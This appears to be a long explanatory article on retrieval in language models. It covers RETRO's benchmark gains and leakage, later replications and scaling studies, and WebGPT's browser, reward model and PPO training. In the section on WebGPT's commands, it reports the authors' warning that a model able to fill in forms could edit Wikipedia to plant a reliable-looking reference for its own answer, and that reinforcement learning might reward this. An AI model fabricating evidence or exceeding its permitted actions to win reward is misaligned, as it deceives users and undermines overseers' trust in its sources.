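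On C4, both RETRO and its baseline did better when the test included chunks that overlapped more with the training data, and RETRO improved more. But RETRO still beat the baseline when the test included only chunks with at most 12.5% overlap, both on C4 and on the other datasets tested this way. The team concluded that leakage accounted for only a modest fraction of the gain, and that RETRO could generalise from what it retrieved.

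This test detects long verbatim copies well but lightly edited ones poorly. For example, a chunk could match a stored passage in seven runs of 8 tokens, separated by single changed tokens. It would pass the 12.5% threshold even though 56 of its 64 tokens were the same.

The new Wikipedia articles are better evidence, because the team had also removed any that overlapped strongly with the training data. The largest model improved from 0.65 to 0.61, or 6%, well under half of its relative gain on C4. Every RETRO model below the largest beat the baseline one size up on C4, but none of the three did on the new articles, though all came close. Retrieval therefore helped less there than a two- to fivefold increase in parameters. Leakage may not explain the whole difference, since 23 encyclopedia articles are a small sample and differ from web text in other ways. Still, they are the best guide to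 how much RETRO gains on text written after its database was built.

### The inflated score on Wikitext103

RETRO's most striking result was on Wikitext103, a standard test made up of Wikipedia articles. Retrieval cut the largest model's perplexity from 10.65 to 2.22. Even the smallest RETRO reached 3.32, far below the largest baseline's perplexity. A perplexity as low as 2.22 is hardly possible for English prose unless the model has access to the text it is predicting.

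RETRO could often copy from the passages it retrieved. Borgeaud and colleagues had removed the test articles from the Wikipedia part of their data, but other websites copy Wikipedia. For the article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe, the retrieved passages contained almost all of the next chunk, apart from differences in formatting. The team presented this example in the paper and acknowledged that leakage partly explained the low perplexities.

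A smaller experiment gives a fairer figure. The team trained a transformer on Wikitext103 alone, added retrieval, and varied the database. Test perplexity was 22.96 without retrieval and 18.97 with Wikipedia as the database, a reduction of 17%. With all of MassiveText as the database, it fell to 3.92. The team's own version of kNN-LM scored 19.54 using the same Wikipedia text as its database. RETRO did slightly better with about 60 million database entries instead of 4 billion, which is good evidence that searching by chunk instead of by token loses little performance.

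Evaluators of today's AI search agents face the same problem, because an agent may find the test question or its answer on the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reported this contamination, to varying degrees, in every benchmark it examined, and recommended isolated test environments and private test sets.

### Where the gain falls, token by token

Norlund and colleagues questioned whether gains at 8 tokens of overlap showed generalisation. They suspected that the gains came entirely from the few overlapping tokens. To test this, they built a RETRO model similar to the 425-million-parameter one and sorted the tokens of their test text by overlap with the passages the model retrieved to predict them.

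Each token's score n is the length of the longest run of tokens that ends at that token and also appears in a retrieved passage. Suppose the text reads "opened in Tokyo in 1964", a retrieved passage contains "held in Tokyo in 1998", and each word is one token. "Opened" and "1964" score 0 because they aren't in the passage. The words "in", "Tokyo" and "in" score 1, 2 and 3 as the matching run gets longer.

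RETRO's average loss (the negative log-probability it gave to the correct token) fell steeply as n rose. At n = 5 it was 6% of the loss at n = 0. Tokens in familiar phrases are easy to predict even without retrieval, which could explain some of the drop, so the researchers compared the loss on each token with retrieval on and off. Retrieval reduced the total loss on overlapping tokens, and at n = 3 and above it almost never made a prediction worse. On tokens that appeared nowhere in the retrieved passages, it helped some predictions and hurt others, with a slightly harmful net effect. The researchers concluded that the gain came "almost exclusively" from overlapping tokens.

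This is compatible with DeepMind's measurements. A chunk that shares no run longer than 8 tokens with the retrieved passages can still share many single words and short phrases with them, and RETRO's gain on that chunk can come from this overlap.

Doostmohammadi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. For each chunk, they measured how much retrieval lowered perplexity, and compared this with two measures of similarity between the chunk and the passages RETRO had used to predict it. The rank correlation was 0.49 for the number of shared tokens and 0.33 for closeness of embeddings, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none. So shared words predict the gain better than similar meaning does, though they leave most of the variation unexplained. The team's improvement from keyword search also supports this conclusion.

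However, not all overlap is copying. Two neighbours contain 256 tokens between them, including many common words, and RETRO still has to work out which few could fit at any point in the text. The result from Norlund and colleagues does count against the stronger claim that RETRO combines retrieved text with its own knowledge to predict words that the passages don't contain.

Both replications were also small. They used a database of 52 billion tokens, about 3% of the size of DeepMind's, and trained on only 6% of its documents. Duplicates were common in this data, which creates more opportunities for copying. Neither team trained a separate baseline. Both used RETRO[OFF] instead, which is a reasonable substitute because the two performed very similarly in DeepMind's tests. They argued that size shouldn't matter because RETRO's gain is nearly constant. This is true across model sizes, but Doostmohammadi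 and colleagues also applied the argument to database size, and DeepMind's figures show that the gain does change with database size.

Shao and colleagues provide some evidence at the larger scale, although with a different system. They placed retrieved passages in the prompt of Llama 2, an ordinary language model from Meta, and varied how strictly they removed documents that overlapped with the test text. The benefit to text prediction shrank as the filter became stricter, so they too attributed most of it to shared wording. Some benefit remained even when they removed every document that shared a run of 8 tokens with the text to be predicted, but this filter, like the one in DeepMind's test, still lets through shorter matches.

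### Is copying a defect?

Copying makes it harder to tell how well RETRO generalises, but it is much less of a problem for grounding, where the aim is to agree with the source. When Borgeaud and colleagues gave RETRO the opening digits of π, it went wrong two digits after the end of the prompt without retrieval. With retrieval, it copied a long string of correct digits from its neighbours, which is more useful than generalising for this task.

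Learning to copy may even be how RETRO learns to use its neighbours. In one experiment by Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann, models trained only on neighbours with little overlap answered about 5% of Natural Questions correctly. Models trained with more overlap answered about 11%, although both kinds had relevant passages to draw on during the test.

More recent research suggests that copying helps keep a model faithful to its sources. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, compared six models' answers to 839 questions that came with source text. Models that reused more of the source's wording made fewer statements that the source didn't support. The team then trained models to produce answers with a lot of copying. One of these models scored 92.8% on a test whose passages contain deliberately false statements and which counts an answer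 as correct if it follows the passage. The best rival method scored 80.2%.

A model that copies well will therefore also copy errors. One of RETRO's own examples shows how easily this could happen. When predicting the 2021 version of Wikipedia's article on the Tokyo Paralympics, RETRO retrieved a page written before the pandemic delayed the event. The page gave the dates as 25 August to 6 September 2020. These were the right dates to predict, because the article went on to mention the original schedule. If the next sentence had been about when the Games actually took place, the same page would have made RETRO more likely to give the wrong year.

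### Answering questions

Bits per byte don't measure whether RETRO can answer questions, so the team also tested the largest model on Natural Questions, after fine-tuning it with 20 DPR passages per question. An answer counted only if it exactly matched an accepted one:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Baseline 7B, no passages | 30.4% |
| REALM | 40.4% |
| DPR | 41.5% |
| RAG | 44.5% |
| RETRO 7.5B | 45.5% |
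| FiD | 51.4% |

Access to the passages raised RETRO's score by 15 percentage points over the baseline. Leakage is less of a concern here because the task is to find the answer in the passages. Shao and colleagues found that removing documents that overlapped with the test had little effect on their own Natural Questions scores.

RETRO still finished about six points behind FiD, a much smaller model that also used DPR to retrieve passages, so the gap probably comes from how the two models use what they retrieve. RETRO stopped improving at 20 passages, whereas FiD had continued to improve with more.

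Borgeaud and colleagues suggested that RETRO relies too little on its encoder. FiD is built on T5, a Google encoder-decoder model whose pretraining trains the decoder to rely on the encoder's output. RETRO's decoder is a language model that can predict text reasonably well by itself, and its neighbours are often of little use in pretraining, so pretraining does less to make it rely on them. The team did not test this explanation, but proposed that future work look for ways to make RETRO use its encoder more.

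## Did retrieval during pretraining prove worthwhile in later work?

Later experiments confirmed that pretraining with retrieval improves a language model, but the improvement depended little on RETRO's special layers. For answering questions, putting retrieved passages in the prompt works better and requires no change to the model. Most later research took this simpler approach.

### NVIDIA's reproduction

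DeepMind did not release RETRO's code or weights, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt it at NVIDIA in 2023. They trained four RETRO models, with 148 million to 9.5 billion parameters, and four GPT models with the same decoder design, training text and number of training steps. The RETRO models retrieved from the same 330 billion tokens of text they were trained on. On held-out text, a 410-million-parameter RETRO reached a perplexity of 10.06, slightly better than the 10.18 of a GPT with 1.3 billion parameters.

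DeepMind had mostly tested RETRO on text prediction, and the NVIDIA team wanted to know whether it also wrote better text and answered questions better. Its gains on these tasks were smaller. The team gave the 1.5-billion-parameter RETRO a Wikipedia database and tested it on FactualityPrompts, which checks generated text against Wikipedia. On factual prompts, Wikipedia supported 16.7% of RETRO's sentences and 12.9% of GPT's when both models always chose the most probable token. When the models sampled randomly from the likelier tokens, the figures were 3.1% and 2.9%, so the way of choosing tokens mattered far more than retrieval did.

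TruthfulQA is a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. RETRO picked the one true answer from a list 23.9% of the time, compared with 22.2% for GPT. Retrieval can't help much with some of these questions, such as "Are you an artificial intelligence?", and a web database contains the misconceptions too. RETRO also reproduced other faults in its database. It was slightly more likely than GPT to produce toxic language when its database was the full training text (40% against 37%), and slightly less likely when it was Wikipedia (35%).

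The team also ran nine standard language tests without task-specific training. RETRO's average accuracy was 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points higher than GPT's at every size. At the largest size, though, RETRO did worse on five of the nine tests, and its average lead came from the three on which it did better. These results don't clearly show that retrieval makes a model more capable in general.

Question answering gave the clearest results. Here the team fine-tuned its largest models and varied where the retrieved passages went:

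| System | Route of the passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | No passages | 36.1% | 45.1% |
| RETRO | Encoder | 40.9% | 59.9% |
| GPT with retrieval | Prompt | 50.9% | 60.9% |
| RETRO++ | Best passage in the prompt, the rest in the encoder | 54.1% | 66.7% |

Moving a single passage from the encoder to the prompt, as RETRO++ does, raised RETRO's score on Natural Questions by 13.2 points. This fits DeepMind's suspicion that RETRO relies too little on its encoder. An ordinary GPT given retrieved text only during fine-tuning also beat the original RETRO by ten points. RETRO++ beat that GPT by 3.2 points, which is the best evidence in the study for pretraining with retrieval, although the passages in RETRO++'s encoder may account for some of the difference.

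GPT's accuracy on the standard tests collapsed to about 24.5% when Wang and colleagues put RETRO's top neighbour in front of the prompt without fine-tuning GPT first. They suggested that GPT gave too much weight to irrelevant passages, which RETRO had learned to ignore in pretraining.

### What remained of the encoder

For *InstructRetro*, also from 2023, Wang and colleagues took a 43-billion-parameter GPT already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trained two versions of it on 100 billion more, one with RETRO's encoder and cross-attention and one without. The retrieval version, with 48 billion parameters, was the largest model pretrained with retrieval at that point. It predicted held-out text about as well as a GPT four times its size would have, and the advantage over GPT did not shrink between 8 and 48 billion parameters.

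The team then gave both versions instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning on examples of requests and good responses. They switched the encoder off for this stage, because a search for text similar to these examples mostly returned irrelevant passages. In the tests that followed, every model had the relevant text in its prompt, and the team ran the retrieval version with its encoder on and off:

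| Test | GPT | Encoder on | Encoder off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 |
| NewsQA | 52.4 | 57.0 | 57.4 |
| NarrativeQA | 53.9 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| DROP | 51.8 | 54.6 | 54.8 |

On the eight short-answer tests, the model with its encoder off scored 7% better than GPT on average, in relative terms. Switching the encoder on lowered the score slightly on every test. On four tests with longer answers, the average gain over GPT was 10% with the encoder on or off.

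The encoder contributed nothing once the passages were in the prompt, but a model pretrained with it still performed better than one pretrained without it. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining with retrieval taught the decoder to make better use of text in its context. The comparison was somewhat biased against the encoder, which was not used during instruction tuning and mostly received passages that the decoder already had. It also doesn't show whether a GPT pretrained with related passages in its prompt would have learned the same skill without an encoder.

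### Chinchilla and the parameter saving

In March 2022, three months after RETRO appeared, DeepMind published evidence that GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, the models behind RETRO's 25-fold parameter saving, were a poor standard of comparison. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way of dividing a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. One of their three methods fitted this formula:

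L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget a developer can reduce one penalty only by increasing the other. All three methods showed that N and D should grow in about equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 training tokens per parameter.

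Developers had instead been enlarging their models while leaving the amount of text at around 300 billion tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| RETRO | 7.5 billion | 419 billion | 56 |

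Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 on a wide range of tasks.

Longer training alone could therefore have given at least a fourfold saving in parameters against Gopher. It is harder to say whether it could have given a 25-fold saving against GPT-3. More text reduces only the third term of the formula, so the loss of a 7.5-billion-parameter model can never fall below E + A/N^α, however long it trains. RETRO's baseline had about 60 training tokens per parameter, which may help explain why it did well against GPT-3 on the Pile without retrieval. But the baseline did much worse against Jurassic-1, so longer training is unlikely to account for the whole saving.

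This objection doesn't apply to RETRO's comparisons with its own baselines, because RETRO and the baselines trained on the same number of tokens. It also doesn't apply to NVIDIA's fourfold saving, since NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter GPT had about 28 training tokens per parameter. However, the fourfold figure comes from held-out parts of the text that filled the database, and the saving was smaller on DeepMind's set of new Wikipedia articles. For new text, a factor of about four is a more plausible upper estimate of what retrieval itself saves than a factor of 25.

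Hoffmann and colleagues, who included several of RETRO's creators, wrote that retrieval in effect increases the text a model sees in training, by a factor of about ten in RETRO's case. If so, RETRO worked partly because models of the time were trained on too little text, which developers could also fix by training them for longer. Developers also have good reason to go beyond 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that ratio is best only for a fixed training budget, and a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run.

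### Large databases for ordinary models

If the prompt is the best place for retrieved text, an ordinary model should be able to benefit from a database as large as RETRO's. DeepMind and NVIDIA hadn't tested this. Shao and colleagues noted in 2024 that both had used their trillion-token databases only to measure text prediction and had switched to small, task-specific collections such as Wikipedia to answer questions.

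Shao and colleagues put the top three passages from their 1.4-trillion-token database in the prompts of existing models. Accuracy on knowledge questions rose steadily as the database grew. With less than 100 billion tokens to search, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 beat the 13-billion-parameter version without retrieval on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions. These are the smaller model's results with different databases:

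| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | Full database |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

The full database was no better than Wikipedia on Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia. On the two exams, retrieval never raised a smaller model's score above a larger model's. The exams need more reasoning, and the weakest models in the study stayed near chance on them even with retrieved text. Retrieved text can replace memorised facts only if the model is capable enough to use it.

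Retrieval also helps when the database contains only the model's own training data. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, trained models at five levels of computation and then let them search that data. They fitted a curve to the MMLU scores without retrieval and used it to estimate how much more pretraining each model would have needed to match its score with retrieval. For the smallest model, retrieval raised accuracy from 48.7% to 60.6%, equivalent to 5.3 times the computation. The multiplier rose to 7.2 for the next model but fell to 2.9 for the largest, which improved from 76.3% to 81.9%.

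Fang and colleagues checked whether the models were just retrieving the test questions from the training data. About 14% of MMLU was present there, but removing passages that overlapped with the questions hardly changed the gain. They concluded that pretraining leaves much of the information in its data unused. The effect was most extreme for rare facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 1.5% from memory and 74.0% with retrieval, with most of the improvement coming from Wikipedia.

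### When retrieval can replace pretraining

Developers with a fixed collection of text can train on all of it or keep some back for retrieval. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off with six models of the open OLMo-2 design, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained each on varying amounts of web text, up to 100 billion tokens, and built databases of up to 20 billion tokens. Some databases held text that was not in the model's training data, and others held part of that data. Like Shao and Fang's teams, they added the retrieved text to the prompt, five passages at a time, and did not use RETRO's encoder or cross-attention. The study therefore measures how much a database helps a model pretrained without retrieval, and does not test pretraining with it.

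Their scaling law takes a formula of the same kind as Chinchilla's, P(N, D), and subtracts a term for retrieval:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C · (N/10⁹)^(−δ) · ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

R is the size of the database in tokens, and L measures how badly the model predicts the correct answer to a test question. The team fitted the constants C, δ, ζ and η separately for each of nine tests. Smaller models gain more from retrieval if δ is positive, and models with less training per parameter gain more if ζ is positive.

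δ and ζ were both positive on seven of the nine tests. For Natural Questions, δ is 0.60 and ζ is 0.26. A model ten times larger, with the same training per parameter, therefore gets about a quarter of the gain from retrieval (10^−0.60 ≈ 0.25). Training a model of the same size on ten times as much text reduces the gain to 55% of its previous value. The formula's average error was 6.3% on combinations of model and training that the team had left out of the fit. A version in which retrieval helped every model equally had an average error of 7.0%.

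Small databases gave most of the benefit. A database with one token per parameter, or 3 billion tokens for the largest model, gave a median of 91% of the largest gain. RETRO's gain on C4, by contrast, depended on a very large database. The tasks probably explain the difference, since many test questions concern facts that appear all over the web, whereas the exact wording of a web page may appear in only one other document. The study's databases were also less than a fiftieth of the size of Shao and colleagues', whose TriviaQA scores kept rising well beyond 20 billion tokens, so gains may not level off as early for obscure facts.

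For models with at least 728 million parameters, searching text they had already trained on gave 72% to 92% of the gain from searching unseen text. The advantage of unseen text was largest for lightly trained models and generally shrank towards zero with more training. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' result and suggests that retrieval mainly helps a model access information that was in its training data but that it can't reliably recall.

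Whether small or large models benefit more depends on the measure. If a passage raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 3%, and that of a wrong answer from 2% to 5%, the model still chooses the wrong one, even though it gives the right one three times the probability. When Singh and colleagues refitted the law to the error rate on six multiple-choice tests, δ and ζ were negative on all of them, so larger and more thoroughly trained models gained more in accuracy. Smaller models gained more only in the probability they gave to the right answer. Accuracy is what matters to users, and on that measure retrieval remains useful as models grow, at least up to 3 billion parameters.

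A token in the retrieval database was worth less than another token of pretraining until the model had trained on about five tokens per parameter. After that, it was worth more, because additional pretraining brought smaller returns. These comparisons are based on the probability the model assigned to the right answer, so they may not hold for accuracy.

### A lookup memory inside the model

Some recent designs share RETRO's original aim of giving a model more memory without a matching increase in computation, but store something other than text. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced Engram, a memory module from Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. At each position, Engram uses a fixed rule, called a hash function, to turn the last two and the last three tokens into row numbers, then fetches the vectors in those rows from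 a large table. A gate compares these vectors with the model's current internal vector and scales them down if they don't fit the context. The model then adds the result to its internal vector. The gate scales the fetched vectors down least at the end of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great".

Cheng and colleagues compared two 26.7-billion-parameter models trained on the same text with the same computation per token. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few for each token. One had 72 selectable experts, while the other had 55 and a 5.7-billion-parameter Engram table. The table raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4% on MMLU, from 48.8% to 50.7% on TriviaQA, and from 50.9% to 55.9% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Surprisingly, this memory helped reasoning more than trivia. The team's explanation is that a model normally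 uses its early layers to recognise common names and phrases, and the table frees those layers for other work.

The finished model relied heavily on its table. When the team switched it off, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension. Removing a part that the model has always trained with may exaggerate that part's importance, but the contrast with InstructRetro, which did not need its encoder, is still large.

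Engram's table is parametric memory. Its contents are vectors that training adjusts, so a reader can't inspect them as passages, and an operator can't update a fact by replacing a document. It keeps RETRO's efficiency and gives up its connection to sources, whereas the prompt-based systems keep the text and give up the special layers:

| System | Lookup during pretraining | Stored material | Route into the model |
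|---|---|---|---|
| RETRO | Yes | Text | Encoder and cross-attention |
| RETRO++ | Yes | Text | Prompt and encoder |
| InstructRetro, encoder off | Yes, for the last 100 billion tokens | Text | Prompt |
| Shao and colleagues | No | Text | Prompt |
| Fang and colleagues | No | Text | Prompt |
| Singh and colleagues | No | Text | Prompt |
| Engram | Yes | Learned vectors | Gated addition inside the model |

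OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish enough detail about their training methods for outsiders to tell whether any current leading model uses RETRO-style pretraining. Their use of retrieval in finished products is easier to see. Fang and colleagues say the "Deep Research" systems of Google, OpenAI and Perplexity probably treat search as a tool that the model controls, which is much closer to WebGPT's approach than to RETRO's.

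## How does WebGPT search the web and write an answer with references?

WebGPT first uses a simple text browser to search the web and collect quotations, then writes an answer from the question and the quotations. The model writes the search commands, so OpenAI could train it both to search and to answer, first by imitating people and then by aiming for answers that people prefer. RETRO's search, by contrast, runs automatically after every chunk, and training can't change it.

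### What the model receives at each step

A language model can only read and write text, so Nakano and colleagues built a program that describes the state of a browser in words. The model reads the description and writes one command. The program carries out the command and describes the new state, and the cycle repeats up to 100 times.

The paper shows one of these descriptions, from an attempt to find out how to train the crows in a neighbourhood to bring gifts:

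| Part of the description | Content in the crow example |
|---|---|
| Question | How to train the crows |
| Quotes | One extract, about crows and their relatives giving gifts to humans |
| Past actions | Search, click, quote, back |
| Title of the current page | Search results for "how to train crows to bring you gifts" |
| Scrollbar | 0–11 |
| Text of the current page | Search results, including pages from PetHelpful and Outside My Window |
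| Actions left | 96 |

The first action was a Bing search. The second opened one of the results, a page called "Gifts From Crows" on the website Outside My Window. The third saved an extract from that page, and the fourth went back to the search results. That leaves 96 of the 100 actions, and the description ends with a prompt for the next one.

The program starts a fresh context at every step, so the description is the model's only memory of what it has done. After the model returns to the search results, it has only the extract from the "Gifts From Crows" page and a record that it visited the page. Quotes also serve as notes, and the model loses anything it reads but doesn't quote unless it opens the page again.

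The program simplifies web pages before the model reads them. It uses Mozilla's Readability software to strip a page down to its main content, then converts this to plain text. Each link gets a number that the model uses to open it, and links to other sites also show the destination's domain. The program extracts the text of PDFs too. It replaces images with their written descriptions, if they have any, so WebGPT can't read a chart unless the page also describes it in words.

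### The commands

The model can use the following commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and opens a page of results |
| Clicked on link, with a link number | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page, with some text | Scrolls to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the text as a reference if it occurs on the current page |
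| Scrolled down or Scrolled up, with 1, 2 or 3 | Scrolls that number of times |
| Top | Scrolls to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Ends browsing and starts the answering phase |
| End: Nonsense or End: Controversial | Ends browsing without an answer |

If the model writes anything else, the program ignores it but still counts it as an action.

The short list of commands also limits how the model can affect the web. It can send queries to Bing and follow existing links, but it can't fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model that could fill in forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning would probably encourage it once the model did it by chance.

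OpenAI lists similar actions for its current web search tool, which can search, open a page and find text within a page. The Bing search service that WebGPT used has closed. Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it would shut down the Bing Search APIs that August, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025).

Most of WebGPT's training questions came from ELI5, a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Many of them already had answers online. To keep the model from copying these answers, the program removes all search results and links that lead to Reddit or the question-and-answer site Quora. It also blocks any page that shares a 10-gram (ten consecutive words or tokens) with the question or the dataset's reference answer, and displays an error message instead.

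This filter is stricter than DeepMind's similarity threshold for RETRO, because a single shared 10-gram blocks a page, however long the page is. A page that paraphrases the answer could still get through.

### How an extract becomes a reference

To quote a passage, the model writes out the text it wants after the Quote command. The program looks for that text on the current page, ignoring differences in capitalization, spacing and link formatting. It stores the extract, with the page's title and domain name, only if it finds a match. For a long passage, the model can write just the beginning and the end, which saves tokens.

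This check rules out the fabricated references that models without search often produce, because the title and domain come from the browser and the quoted words have to be on the page. It doesn't test whether the page is reliable, whether the extract is fair to the rest of the page, or whether the answer the model later writes agrees with the extract.

Browsing ends when the model issues an End command, runs out of actions or reaches a limit on the total length of its references. The model then moves on to the answering phase if it has at least one reference, unless it used the End command to decline to answer.

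### The answering phase

The program now gives the model a new prompt with the question and the numbered extracts, each with its page title and domain. This prompt omits the browsing history and the rest of the pages. The model writes its answer in one go and puts reference numbers in brackets after the claims they are meant to support.

Nakano and colleagues printed WebGPT's answer to a randomly chosen question about why society considers certain words "bad". The model collected five extracts: three from one Vermont Public Radio page, one from a University of Virginia news site and one from the language-learning company Babbel. Its answer cited only the second and third, both from the radio page. The second extract says it is hard to give a single answer because each word has a different history, and WebGPT's answer makes the same point in nearly the same words. The first extract mainly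 introduces an expert who isn't mentioned in the answer.

Because searching and writing are separate phases, the model can't collect more evidence once it starts writing. If the extracts leave a gap, the model can still fill it with knowledge stored in its weights, since the program doesn't prevent it from writing a sentence that no extract supports. OpenAI relied on training to discourage this.

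### Behaviour cloning

GPT-3 couldn't operate the browser at first because it had not been trained on the commands. Nakano and colleagues therefore paid people to answer questions using a graphical version of the browser and recorded their actions. They collected 6,209 of these demonstrations, 5,711 of them for ELI5 questions. The rest covered trivia, school science, fact-checking and questions that people had written while trying out the model.

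Behaviour cloning is ordinary fine-tuning on these recordings. Each step of a demonstration becomes a training example, with the description of the browser as the input and the person's next command as the correct output. Training adjusts the weights to minimise:

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the description at step t, aₜ is the person's next action, and π is the probability the model assigns to that action. At the last step, sₜ is the question with its extracts and aₜ is the person's written answer. The team trained models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters this way.

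People and models had nearly the same information and actions, with two exceptions. People could remember earlier pages, so only the model's version of the browser listed past actions. People also scrolled one step at a time, but the team merged repeated scrolls into single commands for the model to copy. The difference in memory may have made some actions hard to imitate. If a demonstrator returned to a page because they remembered something on it, the model's description of the browser might not show why.

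The team chose when to stop training by how highly a reward model scored the answers, not by how well the model predicted the actions in demonstrations it hadn't trained on. The reward model's score usually kept improving after those predictions had started to get worse.

### The reward model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) had already described this problem with imitation. Training a model to reproduce human text doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as making up a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym. It also encourages the model to copy bad demonstrations along with good ones. In that project, which summarised Reddit posts, OpenAI researchers asked people to choose the better of two summaries, trained a reward model to predict their choices, and then trained the summariser to score well with the reward model.

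The WebGPT team collected 21,548 comparisons. In each one, a person read two answers to the same question, with their references, and rated one as better or both as equal. The team used about 16,000 comparisons to train the final reward models and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. Most of the answers came from 175-billion-parameter models at various stages of development.

The reward model starts as a copy of the behaviour-cloned model. The team removed its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, and trained it to produce a single number instead. Its input is a question and an answer with references, and its output R is a score. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

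P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The difference between two scores is therefore the logit of the preference, the natural logarithm of its odds. Equal scores correspond to a 50% preference, a difference of 1 to about 73%, and a difference of 2 to about 88%. As with Elo ratings in chess, only the gap between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change any predicted preference.

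For each comparison, training minimises −log σ(R(preferred) − R(other)). The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower, so minimising the loss raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The team treated a tie as half a preference for each answer, so the loss for a tie is lowest when the scores are equal.

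The reward model learns only which answer people preferred, not by how much or why. Labellers could rate an answer "much better", but the team merged this with "better". Labellers also marked which claims had support, but training the reward model to predict some of this extra information did not make it significantly more accurate. The reward model's input includes the extracts that WebGPT quoted but not the pages that it read and left out. The reward model may therefore be unable to distinguish an answer that ignores contrary evidence from one for which no such evidence exists.

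### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more probable. For WebGPT, an attempt, or episode, runs from the first search to the finished answer. The reward is:

reward = R(answer) − β Σₜ log[ π(xₜ) / π_BC(xₜ) ]

The first term is the reward model's score, which is given only at the end of an episode. The second is a penalty for moving away from the behaviour-cloned model. It is a sum over every token xₜ that the model writes, comparing the token's probability under the model in training, π, with its probability under the behaviour-cloned model, π_BC. The average of this sum over many episodes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures, in units called nats, how far apart two probability distributions are.

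According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model exploring instead of settling on a single way to answer, and prevents it from producing text so unlike the reward model's training examples that the scores become meaningless. In WebGPT, β was 0.02. The team stopped training the largest model at a KL divergence of about 12 nats per episode, a penalty of roughly 0.24 points. An answer that scores one point higher has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, so this deduction is small, and stopping early probably did more than the penalty to keep the model close to its starting point.

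The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed to prevent a model from changing too much in one update. It maximises the average of:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

A is the advantage, or how much better an action turned out than expected. The ratio ρ is the action's new probability divided by its probability before the update. The clip function limits ρ to a range, which for WebGPT was 0.8 to 1.2 (ε = 0.2). Suppose an action has an advantage of 2. Raising its probability by 20% increases the objective from 2 to 2.4, but raising it by 50% still gives 2.4, so the larger increase has no added benefit. If the advantage is −2 and the probability rises by 50%, the objective falls to −3, because the minimum keeps the full penalty for a change in the wrong direction.

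Schulman and colleagues tested versions with and without these limits on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and one with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39. Clipping compares the model with its own recent version, while WebGPT's KL penalty compares it with the behaviour-cloned model, however many updates have passed.

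A single score after up to 100 browsing actions doesn't show which actions helped. Nakano and colleagues found that writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, even though writing takes far fewer steps. They therefore had the model write 15 more answers from the same references after each complete episode, which roughly halved the number of episodes they needed. They also varied the maximum number of browsing actions between 20 and 100. The training questions were 90% from ELI5 and 10% from TriviaQA.

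### Best-of-n

Best-of-n requires no further training. The system makes n separate attempts at a question, scores each answer with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The three final WebGPT models combine behaviour cloning with best-of-n. They leave out reinforcement learning, which added little once the system could choose among several answers. The smallest model makes 4 attempts, the middle one 16 and the largest 64.

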